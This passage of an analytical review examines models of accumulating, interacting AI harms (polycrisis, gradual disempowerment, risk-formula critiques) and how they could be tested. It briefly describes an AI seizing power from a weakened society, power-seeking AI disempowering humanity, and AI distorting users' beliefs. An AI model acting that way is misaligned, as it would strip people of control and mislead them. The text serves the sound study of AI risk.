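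The story shows how one harm could hamper the response to another, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, yet the trigger in her story is a coordinated attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better illustration would apply the same small shock to a strong society and a weakened one. The categories of harm also overlap. Self-censorship under surveillance appears under both trust and rights, so anyone adding up the harms could count it twice.

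The final step, from collapse to permanent loss, is the weakest. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. This is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but not that recovery would be impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a claim of permanent loss needs its own argument, however severe or long the disruption.

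### Bales's three claims

Bales calls a similar idea a polycrisis and divides it into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. Interactions between them will make the total much worse than the sum of the harms in isolation.
3. The total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The model starts from a world in which AI quickly becomes more capable and more widely used, but no single actor dominates, people can keep up with change and no AI has insatiable goals. These assumptions apply only at the start, and Bales allows one actor to become dominant later as a result of the crisis. Bales argues that the model deserves further study, but does not claim to have shown that governments should act on it.

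For the first claim, Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them have to happen. The number of harms depends partly on how they are divided, since an analyst could count Monday's disinformation separately from Tuesday's. Bales therefore asks for natural and useful divisions.

The second claim distinguishes this model from a list. Bales could have looked for interactions pair by pair, such as hackers stealing the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Instead, Bales looks for harms that weaken society's general ability to respond to problems, because these would make almost every other harm worse. There are four ways this could happen:

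- Unemployment and inequality create a group of people who cannot get into the elite and try to overthrow it, which weakens the state.
- Dealing with frequent attacks and accidents uses up money, staff and public patience, as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, so those with the most power to act have the least reason to.
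- Disinformation makes it difficult for people to agree on what the problems are.

For the third claim, Bales describes three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting and extreme power. People could hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controls the outcome. Or an AI could seize power from a society too disorganised to resist.

In his single-pathway analysis, Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity at 40%, assuming his earlier premises held. If Bales is right about the last route, this figure depends on what else is going wrong. If companies and governments have already given AI systems great power, an AI needs less ability to take the rest. The attempt is also less risky, so even an AI with a weak desire for power might try. A polycrisis could therefore lead to catastrophe by making a takeover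 more likely, and an analyst who added the two risks together would count some futures twice.

### How much interaction adds

Suppose two harms would each cause 10 units of damage alone, but the first doubles the damage from the second. Together they cause 10 + 20 = 30 units, whereas adding the separate estimates gives 20.

If two harms would each cause a loss of 10 alone but 30 together, preventing either one saves 20, because only the other's 10 remains. Two agencies that each prevented one harm could both truthfully claim to have saved 20, although the total was only 30. The extra 10 arises only when both harms occur, so any rule for dividing it between them is partly arbitrary.

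The simple sum is wrong because it adds estimates made for each harm in isolation. An analyst who measured the second harm in a society already suffering from the first would get 20, and adding 10 for the first harm would give the correct total of 30. Loss records from real cyberattacks, for instance, already include the effects of other problems present at the time.

How much the interaction matters also depends on how often the harms occur together. The table shows the expected loss when both harms are equally likely.

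| Chance of each harm | No interaction | Interaction, harms independent | Interaction, harms always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 90% | 18 | 26.1 | 27 |

If both harms are rare and independent, they seldom coincide, so the interaction adds only 5% to the expected damage, compared with 45% if both are common. Interaction therefore matters most for chronic problems such as disinformation and inequality, or for harms with a shared cause. It matters much less for two unrelated disasters that each happen once a century, unless the interaction is far stronger than a doubling.

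Bales also describes loops, in which a harm comes back to make itself worse. Disinformation might damage the way society functions, which increases unemployment, which makes people feel alienated and more willing to believe disinformation. If each trip around the loop adds a fraction g of the harm from the previous trip, an initial harm h grows to

h + gh + g²h + … = h / (1 − g)

With h = 10 and g = 0.5, the total is 20. With g = 0.9 it is 100, and if g is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. g can also be negative. If people respond to each round by undoing half of the damage and then relax somewhat, g is −0.5 and the total falls to about 6.7. A diagram of arrows looks the same in all these cases, so readers can learn little about the danger from the existence of a loop until somebody estimates g.

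### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a decline that can happen without a collapse or a trigger. It argues that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to produce and spread ideas. As AI takes over these roles, each system has less incentive to serve people.

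The harms interact because people who lose influence in one area are less able to resist losing it in another. Companies that grow rich from AI can press governments for favourable rules. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its voters, and culture produced by AI can change what those voters want. As in the first part of "What failure looks like", no AI has to seize power. The competitive pressure to delegate that Growiec and Prettner describe also makes the decline in human influence hard to stop.

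Delegation alone does not disempower people, and Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment existential only if people permanently lose both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people keep their formal authority. For example, a parliament might still have the right to switch off the systems that run the economy but have no other way to keep food in the shops.

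Because this outcome can arrive without a catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term to their earlier formula:

P(E) = p × (1 − Q) + P(E without the catastrophe)

where E is any of their three permanent outcomes. The first term is the risk that runs through a catastrophe, which was 0.62% in the earlier invented example. If gradual disempowerment had a 1% chance of happening without a catastrophe, the total would be 1.62%. The terms can be added because a future either contains the catastrophe or doesn't, even though the same causes may contribute to both.

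Researchers have begun to measure parts of this process. Handa and colleagues (2025), whom Bales cites, analysed millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and classified 43% of use as automation, in which the model does the task with little human involvement. In the other 57%, people used the model to learn or worked on the task with it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for such distortion, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for it. The higher ratings suggest that market pressure alone may not correct the problem.

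Both studies examine how individuals use one company's chatbot, and do not measure whether people who lose economic importance also lose political influence. Without that link, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be only a forecast about jobs. The loss of economic importance is itself uncertain. Bales notes that automation can raise productivity, increase demand for the remaining human work and create new tasks, so the fall in wages or employment might be temporary.

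### Attempts to model the interactions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) is the most systematic recent collection of pathways, and it mostly keeps them separate. Chin draws a flowchart for each of six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each chart runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is generally capable AI, the event is the displacement of human labour and the consequence is a loss of autonomy.

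Chin also classifies the risks along seven dimensions, including whether harm comes from one agent or many and whether causes lead to effects linearly or through feedback. Gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict are classed as non-linear, and the weapons and cyberattack risks as linear. This distinction helps analysts choose a method, because a fault tree suits a linear chain better than a feedback loop. But no arrow connects one flowchart to another. Chin gives only a short example of an interaction, in which an AI race leads an authoritarian government to use AI for a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Chin does not estimate probabilities or severities.

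The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) makes interaction its main theme. It draws on workshops that more than 300 people attended, and uses a formula common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

A threat is someone or something able and willing to cause harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it succeed, and the consequence is the resulting damage. AI can increase all three. If risk is the product of these factors and AI raised each by 50%, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³), while an analyst who looked at only one factor would expect a 50% increase.

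The formula represents how factors interact within a pathway, but it works poorly when one factor creates another. If nobody is hostile, the formula sets the threat to zero, and therefore the risk as well. But the federation warns that poor training and oversight, which are vulnerabilities, could create a threat by producing an AI that works against people. It therefore calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation, and notes that attackers also adapt to defences.

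Some of its examples cross domains. An attack on a power grid could disable military AI systems that rely on electricity, and a conventional strike on a command centre could look like the start of an attack on nuclear forces. However, it introduces its worst cases by domain (biology, nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and military use), so most of the convergence is between AI and one other field. A model of interacting harms would also have to estimate, for instance, how much a cyberattack on hospitals worsens an epidemic.

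Sienicki and Sienicki reject a universal multiplication of risk factors. In such a formula, a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero, but different pathways need different things. A malicious person, for example, can do great harm with an AI that has no autonomy. They instead give separate scores to autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure, and combine them as

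ρ = Φ(ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃, ρ₄)

They call Φ a "placeholder" and do not specify it. This avoids a false formula, but it leaves out how the harms interact. Suppose the four scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. If Φ takes the highest score, the result is 0.6. If Φ treats the scores as probabilities of independent causes, any one of which is enough, the result is about 0.71. If the causes are independent but all four are necessary, the result is 0.0006. A reason to choose one of these rules would matter far more than better estimates of the four scores.

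Sienicki and Sienicki also sketch an equation for a single pathway, with a separate coefficient for each pair of factors. They present it only as an illustration. Their pathway for autonomous misalignment has seven factors, which gives 21 pairs, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the 21 coefficients.

### Adaptation, recovery and possible tests

A sceptic can object that almost any list of harms can be made to converge in a story. Given unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks, a writer can easily invent a way for each to worsen the others. The conjunction fallacy is a particular danger here, because a scenario that combines several harms has many more details than a single-pathway scenario.

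Kasirzadeh replies to a related complaint, that the model is too complex to be useful. She sees this complexity as an advantage because it reflects how the world works and helps researchers identify which connections to monitor. That is a good reason to collect data, but a complex model can still have the wrong connections. Bales has a stronger reply to the charge of storytelling. The claim that some harms weaken society's ability to respond does not depend on a particular sequence of events, so it can be true even if every detailed story about it is false.

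Societies also adapt. A dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that reduces other harms, and AI might make governments more capable. Bales concedes both points but sets them aside to study how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable in a conditional threat model, but the paper therefore cannot show whether harmful interactions are stronger than helpful ones. The historical evidence is also mixed. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of May 2010, which illustrates both hidden fragility and recovery. Automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values, but the market rebounded in less than half an hour.

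Sienicki and Sienicki answer that past adaptation shows only that institutions can improve. Aviation and medicine developed good safety practices, but AI may change faster than regulators can learn, so regulators could improve every year and still fall further behind. Vredenburgh similarly doubts that accumulating harm would give enough warning. The disagreement is therefore about relative speed, which researchers can measure, for instance by comparing how often AI systems gain important new abilities with how long regulators take to respond.

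The hardest objection to answer is that an account with so many links can explain any result. Bales's model has this problem with state power, since weaker governments cannot deal with the harms and stronger ones may become tyrannies. Bales suggests that some states could weaken while others strengthen, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become strong. Each is possible, but together they leave few observations about state power that would count against the model.

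Defenders can avoid this by testing one link at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring narrower quantities, such as the chance that people detect a specified danger in time, or that a service recovers after a specified disruption. To test an interaction between two harms, researchers would need to compare places that suffered neither harm, only the first, only the second, and both. They might look at hospitals hit by similar cyberattacks, in regions with and without a heavy disinformation campaign. If the harms interact as in the worked example, places with both should lose about 30. A loss of 20 would count against the interaction, and a loss below 20 would suggest that dealing with one harm had helped people deal with the other. Researchers would also have to check that the places with both harms were not weaker to begin with.

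If disinformation fell sharply somewhere and the damage from other AI harms did not change, disinformation would probably not be weakening society's response in the way Bales describes. Bales cites 2024 research suggesting that disinformation campaigns had little effect on election results, although better AI could change that. If societies recovered faster from similar disruptions as AI spread, that would count against Kasirzadeh's expectation that they will become less resilient.

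She could still answer that society had not yet reached the critical threshold. She leaves the question of where that threshold lies to later work, so her account is consistent with years of successful recovery followed by a collapse. To make the hypothesis testable, its defenders would have to choose a measure of resilience, such as the time it takes to restore power or hospital services after an attack, and predict how much it will worsen and by when.
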